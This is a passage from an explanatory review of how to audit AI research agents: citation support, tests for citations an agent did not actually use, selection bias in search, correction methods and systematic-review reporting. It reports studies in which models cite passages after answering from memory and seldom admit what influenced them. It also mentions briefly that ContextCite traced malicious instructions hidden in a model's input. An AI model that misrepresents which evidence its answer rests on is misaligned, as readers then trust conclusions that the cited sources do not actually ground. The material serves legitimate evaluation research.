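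### Why scores from different tests cannot be ranked

Three studies from 2026 tested whether sources supported the claims in Google's AI Overviews, with very different results. Xu and colleagues collected 7,583 overviews by running trending searches in March and April, and found that about one claim in nine lacked support. *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports a test that the AI company Oumi ran for the New York Times. Agnoli and colleagues tested health questions in September.

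| | Trending searches (Xu) | Factual questions (Webb) | Health questions (Agnoli) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text that could count as support | All pages cited anywhere in the overview | Only the passages that the links pointed to | Pages cited for that statement |
| Claims without their own citation | Included | Included | Excluded |
| Judge | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | HallOumi++ | HallOumi |
| Claims with support | 89.0% | 67% | 47.1%, or 56.7% after correction |

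The results don't show that AI Overviews got worse between spring and autumn, because the studies used different tests of support and different questions. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page in the overview, while Oumi considered only the linked passage, even if the next paragraph confirmed the claim. Agnoli and colleagues used questions that averaged 44 words, many of them complex. Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of health claims, but their sample was only 74 overviews on trending health topics.

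Even the figure of one in nine is uncertain. In total, 11.0% of claims lacked proper support: 7.0% did not appear in any cited page the researchers read, 2.7% contradicted a cited page, and 1.4% had sources that conflicted with each other. The researchers did not read cited pages on sites such as YouTube and Reddit. If those pages supported every claim they might have supported, the total would fall to about 5.3%. The judge could also have missed errors. It matched human checkers on 98 of 100 claims, but only 20 of those came from the "clear" category, which makes up 85% of all claims.

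Benchmarks for research agents differ in similar ways. DeepResearch Bench measures the percentage of citations that support their claims, as Yu and colleagues explain. ReportBench also checks uncited statements against the web, according to *Autonomous Research Agents*. Company rankings can also change from one study to another. A Claude model had the highest support score in Onweller and colleagues' test, but the newer Claude models overstated their evidence more than the GPT-5.6 models did in Singha Roy and colleagues' test. Comparisons are safer within one study, where every system gets the same questions and judge.

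Citation scores don't measure accuracy. In Oumi's test, 91% of the overviews answered the question correctly, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by their sources. Agnoli and colleagues compared the overviews with scoring guides written by physicians and found no relationship between how well the sources supported an answer and how accurate and complete it was. Overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them. One possible explanation is post-rationalization, in which a model finds sources to fit an answer it has already formed, but the study could not test this.

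## Did the agent use the source it cites?

Research agents may cite sources they did not use, even when those sources support their claims. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested six small language models and found that 1% to 16% of the checkable claims came from the model's memory rather than the supplied passages. Most of these claims still carried citations. The rates vary a lot with the test, and most of the evidence comes from small models answering short questions, so the rate for commercial research agents is uncertain.

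A reader who only wants to know whether a claim is true may not care whether the agent used the source it cites. If the cited trial found that the supplement cut the time to fall asleep by 8 minutes, the claim has good support either way. Wallat and colleagues worry more about fields such as law and medicine, where documents are hard to check and readers may assume the answer came from the cited source.

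Faithfulness matters more to someone judging the report as a whole. Suppose the agent's training data favoured the supplement, and the agent wrote its conclusion from memory and then cited four studies that agreed. The conclusion would appear to rest on those studies, but it actually came from training data that the reader cannot inspect and that may be out of date. Even if the agent read a large new trial with the opposite result, the report might not change.

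### The planting test

Wallat and colleagues designed a test for post-rationalization. They took a few words from a cited answer, added them to a different passage and ran the model again. If the model then cited the altered passage, the citation probably depended on matching words rather than on where the answer came from.

Wallat and colleagues tried this on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to write cited answers. The model cited the altered passage 12% of the time when the passage was random and 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited. They had no control to show how often the model would have cited the passages without the added words.

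Khan and Bhuyan added a control and used a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7 billion parameters. Their test has three steps:

1. The model answers a question from five fixed passages and ends each sentence with one citation.
2. The researchers copy four consecutive words from a sentence and add them to the end of a passage that the sentence did not cite.
3. The model answers again. The researchers find the sentence that best matches the original and check whether it now cites the altered passage.

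In one case, the question was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model answered "Heath Ledger" and cited passage 1, an article about Ledger that mentions the role. Passage 4 summarized an episode of a Batman cartoon and mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. Khan and Bhuyan added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to passage 4. The model gave the same answer but now cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still available and supported the claim.

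The score subtracts the control:

Effect of planting = citation rate with the planted words − citation rate without them

For one set of questions, the citation moved to the altered passage in 52 of 371 sentences (14.0%), compared with a control rate of zero.

The control has to be zero in this version of the test. The researchers chose a passage that the sentence did not cite, and removing the planted words restores the original input. They also set the model to always choose its most likely next word, so it repeats its original answer, which doesn't cite that passage there.

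In another version, Khan and Bhuyan planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence, then counted citations to it anywhere in the answer. The control rate was 100%, because they chose only passages that the answers cited without planting. With planting, 79% to 90% of answers cited the passage, so the effect was −10 to −21 points and this count gave no evidence of post-rationalization. When they counted only citations in the matching sentence, they did find post-rationalization, with effects of 11 to 20 points.

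They also tested three research agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. Other teams had built these from the same 7B model using reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model mainly for correct final answers. The table shows how often the citation moved to a passage that the model had not previously cited.

| Question set | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
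| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Across the three Wikipedia sets, the original model had 145 moved citations out of 1,123, closer to one in eight than to the paper's "one in seven". The rate was much lower on web pages, and Khan and Bhuyan could not tell why.

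None of the agents improved detectably. The only statistically significant change was in R-Search, which scored 3.0 points higher than the original model on RAGTruth, where higher is worse. This makes sense because, during training, an agent that answers correctly but cites the wrong passage still gets the full reward for its answer.

The study could have missed a modest improvement, since it had an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about seven points and less chance of detecting a smaller one. The researchers also gave every model the same five passages, whereas these agents normally run their own searches. Search-R1 answered "I don't know" to 42% of the NQ questions, against 30% for the original model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again.

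These rates also don't reliably measure the share of citations that are unfaithful. After planting, the altered passage contains part of the claim, so a model that cites it may be following the instruction to answer from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this but did not check how often it happened. The test can also miss unfaithful citations, because a model that answers from memory and then cites the best match may keep citing the original passage after the planting. The true share could therefore be higher or lower, and the test mainly shows how easily a few planted words can change which passage a model cites.

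### Changing a fact in the source

Abbas and colleagues tested whether the answer came from the passages. They found a date or number that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. A model that repeats the false value has used the passages, and a model that gives the original value has relied on memory.

In one example, the researchers changed the year of the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, but the model still wrote 1977 and cited three of the passages. In another, they changed the date of the first iPhone to 1967. The model repeated that date with a citation, which was faithful even though the answer was wrong.

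Within the Qwen2.5 family, the share of claims from memory rose from 1.2% at 0.5 billion parameters to 13.3% at 14 billion. It was 8.2% for the 7B model that Khan and Bhuyan used, and 15.7% for a Llama model of similar size. Larger models probably remember more answers, so the problem may not disappear as models grow, but the study did not test any above 14 billion parameters.

The rate also depends on the size of the change. For the 7B model, it was 4.6% when the researchers moved dates by two to five years and 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. A model may read a passage and sensibly reject an impossible date, which isn't a failure to use the source, so the smaller changes give the better estimate.

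Small mistakes in the test can also have a large effect on the results. Abbas and colleagues at first changed the text of each passage but not its title. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could give the year as 2029, and a model that took 2016 from the title would wrongly appear to be using its memory. When they also changed the titles and excluded questions that contained the original value, the rate at which the 7B model appeared to use its memory fell from 18.7% to 8.2%.

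Abbas and colleagues also tried four programs that check whether a passage supports a claim. The programs were little or no better than chance at picking out the claims that came from the model's memory. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to post-rationalization, but that explanation does not fit the experiment very well, because the altered passages contradicted the remembered dates and a good checker should have detected many of the conflicts. Their argument does hold for ordinary pages. If a page agrees with the model's memory, even a perfect check of citation correctness will pass a claim that came from memory.

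### Removing sources

Another approach is to remove a source and see how the answer changes. Unlike checking citations, this can reveal that the agent relied on a page it didn't cite.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove many sources at once. Their method splits the supplied text into sources, usually sentences, and deletes a random half or so of them. It then measures how likely the model would be to write its original answer from what remains. After about 32 rounds with different deletions, it fits a simple equation:

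log-odds of the original answer ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

*v*₁ is 1 if source 1 is present and 0 if it is missing, and *w*₁ is its influence score. The log-odds are a rescaled probability that can take any value, which makes the equation easier to fit. The fitting method assumes that only a few sentences matter for any given claim, so it pushes most scores to zero. In one example, 32 rounds were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

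ContextCite works well when one source clearly drives the answer. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid malicious instructions in the text, ContextCite ranked those instructions as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

Tracing a statement to its source works less well when the statement follows from an earlier one. Suppose a model writes that someone was born in 1990 and is therefore 34. The birth year may trace back to a source, but the age may not, because the model can calculate it from the year it just wrote. Research reports contain many such inferences, including most of their conclusions.

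ContextCite also did no better than chance when Abbas and colleagues used it to identify claims the model made from memory. They think this is because removing a passage shows how much it contributes to a claim, not where the claim came from. If the model also remembers the fact, deleting the passage may barely change the answer, even if the model read it there.

Later methods aim to reduce the computation that removal requires or to improve its accuracy. *AttriBoT* (2024) removes sources one at a time but saves computation by reusing earlier calculations, substituting a smaller model and testing groups of sentences before single ones. *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) reports an average accuracy gain of about 10.7% over earlier methods. However, it measures accuracy by whether the top-ranked sentence matches the correct one in a dataset, and the model did not necessarily use the sentence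 that contains the answer.

### When several sources agree

Removal tests can fail badly when sources repeat each other. Suppose an agent has no memory of the topic and concludes that the supplement works if the agent has at least one favourable study. The table shows the influence score each study would get, where 1 means the conclusion depends entirely on that study.

| Invented example | One study | Two agreeing studies | Four agreeing studies |
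|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one study at a time | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove studies at random, as ContextCite does | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Average over every order of adding the studies | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

With two or more studies, removing any one changes nothing, so a tester who removes one at a time would conclude that none mattered. Random removal gives each study some credit, but that credit shrinks quickly as more studies agree. (ContextCite's real scores would differ because it uses log-odds.) The last row is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. It divides the credit evenly but requires testing every combination of sources. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) describes this as feasible only for small numbers of documents.

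Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured the problem in long documents, where a figure in a chart may reappear in the text or the summary. They chose questions that four models had answered correctly and whose key fact appeared more than once in the supplied pages. When they hid only the location the dataset listed as the source, 76% to 94% of the answers stayed correct, compared with 20% to 53% when they hid every copy they had identified. For 41% to 56% of the answers, hiding the listed location made no difference, but hiding every identified copy made the answer wrong.

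These ranges come from only 25 to 32 answers per model, but the effect was large in all four models, including OpenAI's recent GPT-6.1 Sol. When a fact had copies, ContextCite split the credit much as in the invented example, and the listed source received about a third of the score of a unique source.

Hiding every copy of a fact shows whether the answer depends on it, but not which copy the model read. If the model cites one of two studies that agree, no removal test can settle whether it used that study or the other. An auditor could still remove both to learn whether the conclusion depends on their findings, which is often more useful to know.

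Finding all the copies is hard, though. Yuan and colleagues built an automatic detector that found 55% of the pages with copies, and 68% of the pages it flagged had one. Web pages often repeat the same press release or news story, so a research agent's sources probably overlap at least as much.

### Looking inside the model

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the parts of a model that produce citations. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model whose internal calculations anyone can inspect.

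They ran the model twice on each question, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", the relevant document might be "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." They then copied internal values from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching, and measured whether the model became more or less likely to follow its answer with an opening bracket, which starts a citation, instead of a full stop.

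The model seemed to rely on matching names. An early part of the network marked "Uganda" as a word that appeared in both the document and the question. The question's text was the same in both runs, but changing the internal value at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation. Van Dort and Heuss had expected the values at the answer itself, "Kampala", to matter more. They suggest that a process running alongside answering may determine whether the model cites, regardless of how it found the answer.

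Such a shortcut could explain the Heath Ledger case, where the cartoon summary already mentioned Batman and the Joker and needed only the actor's name to look like a match. But van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produces its answers, so they could not show that answering and citing are separate. They also studied one small model and documents that contained a single fact.

The evidence that these components affect citation is stronger. Turning up the components that promote citation restored more than 90% of missing citations and had little effect on the answers. Turning down the ones that citation depends on removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations. On harder questions with several documents, turning up the same components raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1% to 2.4%, a real increase, but still very low.

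### What would testing cost in a live product?

Removal tests take a lot of compute. ContextCite's 32 rounds use about 32 times as much as the original answer, according to Cohen-Wang and colleagues. The rounds can run in parallel, and after that, tracing further claims in the same answer takes very little compute. But 32 rounds may not be enough for a research agent. *Tokengeist* (2026) applied ContextCite to conversations with a median of 77 sentences and found that even 64 rounds were too few to determine all the scores. A research agent that reads a dozen web pages could have thousands of sentences to score.

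Testing whole documents leaves fewer sources to test but still requires repeated runs. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) reruns the model four times without each piece of information. For the six studies in the sleep example, that would mean 24 extra runs. Testing every combination of the six four times each would take 256 runs, and 12 documents would take more than 16,000.

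These figures cover only the writing stage. An early study can also affect later searches, and removing it from the final set of documents would not measure that effect. A tester would have to repeat the research each time, on a web that may have changed since the original run.

Tests that need less computation are less reliable. Abbas and colleagues built a detector that needs only two passes through the model, one with the sources and one without. It was better than chance at ranking claims by how likely they were to come from memory, but at best 45% of the claims it flagged came from memory. The detector mostly detected whether the model already knew a fact, and models often know a fact and use the source anyway. Even if missing a claim from memory is three times as bad as a false alarm, flagging claims would have reduced the total harm by less than 8% for five of the six models.

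The easiest option is to ask the model what it relied on. Zhou and colleagues tested this by giving 11 leading models short questions along with a user's suggested answer. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave that answer when it saw the suggestion, but at most once in four runs without it. Nine of the models acknowledged an influential suggestion only 1% to 31% of the time. GPT-5 mini did so 71% of the time, but it also reported being influenced by 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

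Zhou and colleagues used their rerun results to teach smaller models when to credit a piece of information. For one 8B model, balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on influential and non-influential suggestions, rose from 0.49 to 0.86 (guessing scores 0.50). The trained model can report its sources without extra runs, but it still made mistakes in about one in six responses across several types of information. Zhou and colleagues recommend using such reports alongside reruns in high-stakes settings.

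Users of commercial agents can't run most of these tests themselves. ContextCite and activation patching both require control over what the agent reads. ContextCite also needs word probabilities, which are not available for leading closed models, and activation patching needs access to the model's internals. A company could test a sample of its agent's reports and publish the results. It could also offer a test on request, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest for ContextCite, so that a user pays the extra cost only when the origin of a claim is important.

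## Can a user tell what evidence was left out?

A user usually can't tell from the report alone. Checking the citations shows whether the cited pages support the claims, but not what the agent left out. A list of the pages it read but didn't use would help, although it couldn't include evidence that the agent's searches never found.

In the sleep example, all four citations could be correct. Yet the six studies the agent opened average 0.67 on the scale from −1 (unfavourable) to +1 (favourable), while all 20 relevant studies average 0.20. A report that faithfully summarizes those six will make the supplement look much better than the full set does.

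Selection bias is the part of this gap caused by how the agent searches rather than by chance. An agent that picked six of the 20 studies at random would still open at least five favourable ones about 19% of the time, so one lopsided search is weak evidence of bias.

Huang and colleagues point out that a cited source can support a claim and still be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. They checked claims from research reports against the wider scientific literature. Of the unaltered claims in their test set, 27% lacked support. They chose important and risky claims, so the rate for a whole report is probably lower. The figure also combines claims with good, bad and no citations, so it does not show how often a correct citation misleads.

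### How early results steer a search

The first pages an agent reads can change what it searches for next. Xiao and colleagues ran a public research agent, Open Deep Research, in pairs of runs that began with the same query. The search results listed supporting documents first in one run and opposing documents first in the other. By the fourth search, 64% of the pairs had different queries. The researchers had set the model to give the same response whenever it received the same input, so the queries could differ only because the agent had read different documents.

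*Explore Before Committing* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in searches for a single right answer. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions about hard-to-find facts, about 78% of failed searches went wrong at the exploration stage, before the agent had found a reliable direction. Agents that looked into specific candidates but rarely changed direction succeeded only 25% of the time. On GAIA, another benchmark, only about 6% of failures began at the exploration stage, so the problem depends heavily on the task.

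Their remedy is to list up to five possible directions, search each one separately and compare the evidence before answering. On a small version of BrowseComp, this raised one model's accuracy from 46.7% to 60.0%. Picking the best of five ordinary searches reached 58.3%, so most of the gain seems to come from searching several times. The method is still useful for an audit because it summarizes the evidence and open questions for each direction, and the final answer includes reasons for rejecting the weaker alternatives.

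An agent may also settle for an easy answer. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests this by adding one plausible document that directly states an answer that conflicts with the truthful records, which remain available. It reports that agents do not consistently gather and reconcile the records when such an answer is available.

A user's guess can also steer the search. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* tested models with questions about fictional people and events. The user either suggested no answer or gave a wrong one that they half-believed and wanted checked. The table shows how many percentage points the wrong guess took off three rates. Counter-evidence here means a document that supports the right answer.

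| Model | Correct answers | Searches that returned counter-evidence | Searches in which the model opened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | No detected drop | No detected drop | No detected drop |

Luna mostly failed to find the counter-evidence, so an activity log would not show it. Qwen3-Next often found it but didn't open it, which a log would show. MiniMax usually opened it, but in 45% of those cases still gave a wrong answer that named the user's candidate. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) similarly distinguishes bias in how a model selects evidence from bias in how it interprets it.

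The researchers also told the models to search for evidence against their leading answer. MiniMax then opened counter-evidence 7 points more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. A long list of opposing pages in a log therefore doesn't show that the agent gave them any weight. The tests were artificial, with documents of about 17 words each. Luna's result may also be partly due to the search tool, which matched words, so a query containing the wrong name would bring up pages about the wrong person.

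### Correcting for selective reading

If an auditor knows how likely the agent was to read each document, statistics can partly undo the selection. Xiao and colleagues do this with a method called CESS, short for Causal Evidence Selection Correction. It estimates the average score of a candidate pool from the few documents that the agent read:

1. Before the search, a statistical model predicts the score of every document in the pool, including those the agent will never open. The average of these predictions is the starting estimate.
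2. When the agent reads a document, CESS compares its actual score with the prediction.
3. CESS gives that prediction error more weight if the agent was unlikely to pick the document, or unlikely to search for that long. An unlikely pick stands in for the other documents that the agent tends to miss.

In symbols, before some later adjustments:

estimate = average prediction + (1/*K*) × sum of (actual score − predicted score) / (*N* × *p* × *s*)

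*K* is the maximum number of search rounds and *N* is the number of documents in the pool. For each document the agent reads, *p* is the probability of picking it in the round when it is read, and *s* is the probability that the search lasts until that round.

Suppose a pool has four documents with scores of +1, +1, −1 and −1, so its average is 0. The agent reads only one, picking each +1 document with probability 0.4 and each −1 document with probability 0.1. Without correction, the expected score is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6.

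Now suppose the model predicts 0 for every document. The corrected estimate is 1/(4 × 0.4) = 0.625 if the agent reads a favourable document and −1/(4 × 0.1) = −2.5 if it reads an unfavourable one. Over many searches, the estimates average 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × (−2.5) = 0, which is the right answer.

The correction removes the bias, but any single estimate can be far off, and −2.5 is not even possible on a scale from −1 to +1. In this example the average size of the error is 1.0 with or without the correction. Better predictions reduce the swings:

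| Predicted scores | Estimate after a favourable document | Estimate after an unfavourable document | Average over many searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for all four | 0.625 | −2.5 | 0 |
| +0.5 for the favourable, −0.5 for the unfavourable | 0.3125 | −1.25 | 0 |
| +1 for all four | 1 | −4 | 0 |

Xiao and colleagues prove that the long-run average is right even when the predictions are bad, as long as the recorded probabilities are correct and the agent has some chance of picking each document in every round.

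A user reads one report, not the average of thousands, so CESS allows some bias to make its estimates steadier. It keeps only about half of the correction in the main tests and limits the result to between −1 and +1. In the first row of the table, the limit alone would turn −2.5 into −1. This would raise the long-run average from 0 to 0.3 but reduce the average size of the error from 1.0 to 0.7.

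### Does the correction work?

Xiao and colleagues tested CESS on questions from medical systematic reviews and on debate topics. The table gives the average distance between each estimate and the pool's true average.

| Test | Average of documents read | Predictions alone | CESS | Reduction from using CESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 systematic-review questions, four rounds | 0.174 | 0.257 | 0.158 | 9.2% |
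| Public agent on 36 debate topics, first two rounds | 0.573 | 0.240 | 0.229 | 60.1% |
| 36 debate topics, up to ten rounds | 0.411 | 0.420 | 0.310 | 24.5% |

The 60.1% figure is less impressive than it looks because the predictions alone, which ignore everything the agent read, cut the error by 58%. The logged probabilities and the documents therefore added little. The uncorrected average was also easy to improve on, because it rested on only two documents. The gain was modest on the review questions, which are a harder test.

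In the ten-round test, a simpler method was more accurate than CESS, with an error of 0.243. It moved the average of the documents read three-quarters of the way towards the typical average from earlier questions. CESS also got the direction of the evidence (favourable, unfavourable or neutral) wrong in 52% of searches, compared with 42% for the uncorrected average. With the public agent, CESS had lowered that rate from 49% to 31%. A user who mainly wants to know which way the evidence leans could not rely on CESS in either test.

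CESS made the estimates less dependent on the order of the search results. In the ten-round test, the gap in estimates between searches that ranked supporting documents first and searches that ranked opposing documents first fell from 0.96 to 0.16. Without the logged selection probabilities, the gap was 0.43, so they accounted for about a third of the improvement.

### Documents the agent could not reach

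The correction fails if the agent had no chance of reading some documents in the pool. CESS then gives a range instead of a single number, calculated by treating those documents first as all unfavourable and then as all favourable.

Suppose five of the eight unfavourable sleep studies are in a database that the agent cannot search. The 15 reachable studies average (12 − 3)/15 = 0.60. The pool average would be (9 − 5)/20 = 0.20 if the other five were all unfavourable and (9 + 5)/20 = 0.70 if they were all favourable. The width of this range, 0.50, is twice the unreachable share of the pool.

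Reporting this range is honest but often uninformative. Xiao and colleagues simulated an agent that always made the same choice in the same situation, which left only 3.6% of the documents reachable on average. The range contained the true average in all 16,000 simulated cases, but it was about 1.93 wide on a scale that spans 2, so it ruled out very few values.

### Why a corrected score does not explain the bias

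A corrected score estimates what the pool supports. It can't show whether the ranking, the agent's choices or an early stop caused the skew.

Suppose the sleep agent reads studies that average 0.67 with one search engine and −0.10 with another. Switching engines changes the average by 0.77, but a perfect correction would return the pool average, 0.20, for both searches, so the corrected scores would show no difference. Xiao and colleagues prove this in general: if a method recovers the pool average whatever the search policy, comparing its results under two policies cannot measure the effect of switching between them.

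A tester can measure that effect only by changing the policy and running the search again. Xiao and colleagues did this in 4,800 runs, with documents picked either by the agent or at random, and the search ended either by the agent or at a fixed limit. The effect of the agent's document choices on a given question was moderately consistent over three repeats (a reliability of about 0.68, where 1 is perfect). The effect of its stopping decisions was much less consistent (about 0.10), so a tester would learn little from a few reruns about whether an agent stopped too soon on a particular question. Differences between CESS scores correlated only weakly with the measured effect of the agent's choices (0.24 and 0.27 for the two models).

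### Could a commercial agent log the probabilities?

For ordinary web searches, a user probably can't tell what evidence was left out, at least in the form that CESS needs. Xiao and colleagues replaced the public agent's search tool with one that drew documents at random from a fixed collection. They set and recorded the probabilities themselves rather than finding them in the agent's existing logs. Every document had at least about a 1% chance of being drawn in each round. In the ten-round test, they handled stopping similarly, converting the model's advice to stop or continue into a set probability and then drawing at random.

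A commercial agent usually gets a ranked list from a search engine and chooses from it. The company runs the model, so it could record how likely the model was to open each result. But the agent can't choose a page that the query didn't return, and the web contains vastly more pages than any list. Xiao and colleagues state that their guarantee applies only to the specified pool, not to the open web.

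The company could estimate the probabilities instead. In a simulation, probabilities estimated from visible features of the ranking worked as well as exact ones, although real search engines are much messier than the simulated one. The company could also make the agent occasionally open a random page from further down the results, though some of that reading would be wasted. This would be hard to justify in every user's search but reasonable in the company's own tests. In those tests, it could also keep the collection of documents fixed and publish how much the documents its agent reads differ from the pool.

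### Who would choose the pool?

The quality of the pool limits how meaningful its average is. By default, CESS gives every document equal weight, so a trial of 12 people counts as much as one of 1,200. On the review questions, the scores also record only the reported direction of a result, not the size of the effect or its medical benefit.

Reasonable changes to the rules for including and weighting studies can change the average a lot. If the eight unfavourable sleep studies are small and count half as much as the others, the average rises from 0.20 to (12 − 4)/(12 + 4) = 0.50. If the pool includes only randomized trials, and four of those are favourable and six unfavourable, the average is −0.20. The same agent could therefore look biased or fair depending on which pool it is compared with. Xiao and colleagues let the auditor weight studies by quality and remove duplicates, as long as the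 auditor sets the rules for doing so in advance.

Whoever chooses the pool of documents can strongly influence the verdict. A company could pick documents that its own search tool finds easily, while a critic could pick ones the tool misses. Published systematic reviews are a good compromise because their studies were chosen for another purpose, but they cover only some questions and may miss newer studies.

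*DRBench Pro* (2026) scores a report's coverage against a predefined structure of knowledge on the topic instead of a fixed set of documents. It measures breadth across the main research directions separately from depth within each one, and the rankings of 16 agents differed substantially between the two measures. Someone still has to decide what belongs in the structure.

A user could also ask a second agent to check a claim with new searches. Huang and colleagues built such a checker. With GPT-4.1, it agreed with their expert-reviewed labels on 83.4% of claims and cost $1.16 per claim. Checking claims in groups of ten lowered the cost to $0.21 per claim but made the checker slightly less accurate. This method doesn't need a pool, but the second agent also selects its sources, and it may well miss the same studies if it uses the same search engine.

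### How systematic reviews report exclusions

People who write systematic reviews have faced the same problem for decades. A systematic review tries to find and assess all the studies on a question, and its readers need to know which ones the reviewers rejected. *The PRISMA 2020 statement* sets out the main reporting standard, a 27-item checklist that requires reviewers to state their rules for including and excluding studies.

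The companion guide, *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration*, recommends a flow diagram that counts the records at each stage, from the first search to the final set of studies. In one example, reviewers found 1,333 records, screened the 1,092 that remained after removing duplicates, read 34 papers in full, and included six.

The diagram gives the main reasons for rejecting papers after a full reading, but it may not name the papers. Authors should therefore also cite any study they excluded that seems to meet the rules, and explain why they excluded it. The guide also suggests listing potentially relevant studies that the authors could not access, and says they should clearly state any exclusion that readers might dispute. In the example above, the authors would need to explain at most 28 rejected papers, not all 1,086 records that they screened and left out.

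Many systematic reviews don't cite the articles they excluded. *Changing patterns in reporting and sharing of review data in systematic reviews* (Nguyen, Kanukula and colleagues, 2022) examined 300 reviews from late 2020. All reported how many records their searches had found, but only 22% cited even one excluded article, and only two shared the full list of studies they had screened. These reviews came out just before PRISMA 2020, but the 2009 version or its guide already recommended citing excluded articles.

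Systematic reviews still often fail to justify their exclusions. *Reporting and methodological quality of systematic reviews underpinning clinical practice guidelines* examined 90 reviews behind guidelines for low back pain and found that justifying exclusions was among the lowest-scoring items, at 46%.

A standard may have little effect unless someone enforces it. Nguyen and colleagues found no evidence that reviews citing a reporting guideline were more complete than the others. But 64% of the reviews in journals that specialize in reviews cited an excluded study, compared with 20% elsewhere. The 64% is imprecise because only 14 of the 300 reviews came from these journals. Researchers who publish there may also be more careful. Strict editing is still a plausible explanation, since some of these journals check reporting closely.

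Nguyen and colleagues suggest that authors sometimes omit details because they did not record them during the work. A research agent can avoid this problem by automatically recording every page it visits. Review standards are also starting to cover AI. PRISMA 2020 provides for separate counts of records excluded by people and by automated tools, and *PRISMA-LLM* (2026) proposes that authors distinguish human decisions from those of language models and describe how errors affected the review.

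### What a useful list of discarded evidence contains

A research agent could adapt the PRISMA approach by showing a short list of near misses, with counts for everything else. Suppose the sleep agent's searches returned 11 of the 20 relevant studies. Its list might look like this:

| Invented example | What happened | Finding | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial A, 240 adults | Read, not cited | Unfavourable | Half the usual dose |
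| Trial B, 18 adults | Read, not cited | Favourable | No control group |
| Two studies | Page did not load | Unknown | Paywall |
| Three studies | In the results, not opened | Unknown | Agent reached its page limit |

The finding column matters most because it shows which exclusions could change the conclusion. Trial A is larger than many sleep studies and contradicts the report, so it belongs at the top. Without the finding column, the reader would have to open every page to see which ones contradict the report. Rasheed and colleagues propose measuring whether a report discloses such contradictions.

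The agent's reasons for leaving out a study should be facts that a reader can check. A reader can check whether a study had "no control group", but "low quality" is hard to dispute. A specific reason also lets the reader test whether the agent was consistent. If it dropped Trial A because of its dose, the four studies it cited should have used the usual dose. If one of them did not, the stated rule can't be the whole explanation. The test is stronger if the agent writes down its rules before it sees any results, because it is then harder to invent a rule to exclude a study with inconvenient results. Passing the test does not prove that the stated reason was the real one.

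The numbers should also add up. The agent cited four studies, read and dropped two, failed to load two and left three unopened, which accounts for all 11. Anyone with the activity log could check that each study the search returned appears exactly once in the agent's account. A real search would also return many irrelevant pages and duplicates, and a count of those is probably enough. But an agent could wrongly label an important study "irrelevant", so anyone should be able to see the full log.

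The agent cannot list the other nine studies because they never appeared in its search results. It can show its queries, the databases it did not search, and whether it chose to stop or reached a limit. A reader who knows the field may notice that every query contained the word "benefits", or that the agent never searched a register of clinical trials. Other readers would need a fixed pool of studies or a second search to discover that anything was missing.

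## How can the reliability of a source be estimated?

Researchers mostly estimate a source's reliability from expert ratings, its agreement with other sources, or a language model's assessment. These methods work reasonably well for large news outlets but much less well for sources that are new, local, specialist or at odds with the majority. Most of the methods also don't account for whether sources are independent of each other.

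### Why independence matters

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a source that is right 80% of the time reports that the claim is true. The source is four times as likely to report this if the claim is true (80%) as if it is false (20%), so the odds move from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%. If a second, independent source of the same quality agrees, the odds multiply by four again, to 16:1, or 94%. If the second source copied the first, it would have repeated the first report whether or not the claim was true, so the odds stay at 4:1.

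| Sources reporting that the claim is true | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One, right 80% of the time | 4:1 | 80% |
| One, right 90% of the time | 9:1 | 90% |
| Two independent, each right 80% of the time | 16:1 | 94% |
| The same two, but one copies the other half the time | 6:1 | 86% |
| Ten, of which nine copy the first | 4:1 | 80% |

Adding an independent source of modest quality helps more here than replacing the original with a better one. In the sleep example, four independent studies that were each right 80% of the time would raise the probability that the supplement works to 99.6%. If all four reported the same trial, the probability would be 80%, but a reader who saw four links to respectable journals could not tell the two cases apart. Studies can also share an error without copying each other, for example by using the same flawed sleep tracker.

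### Expert ratings of outlets

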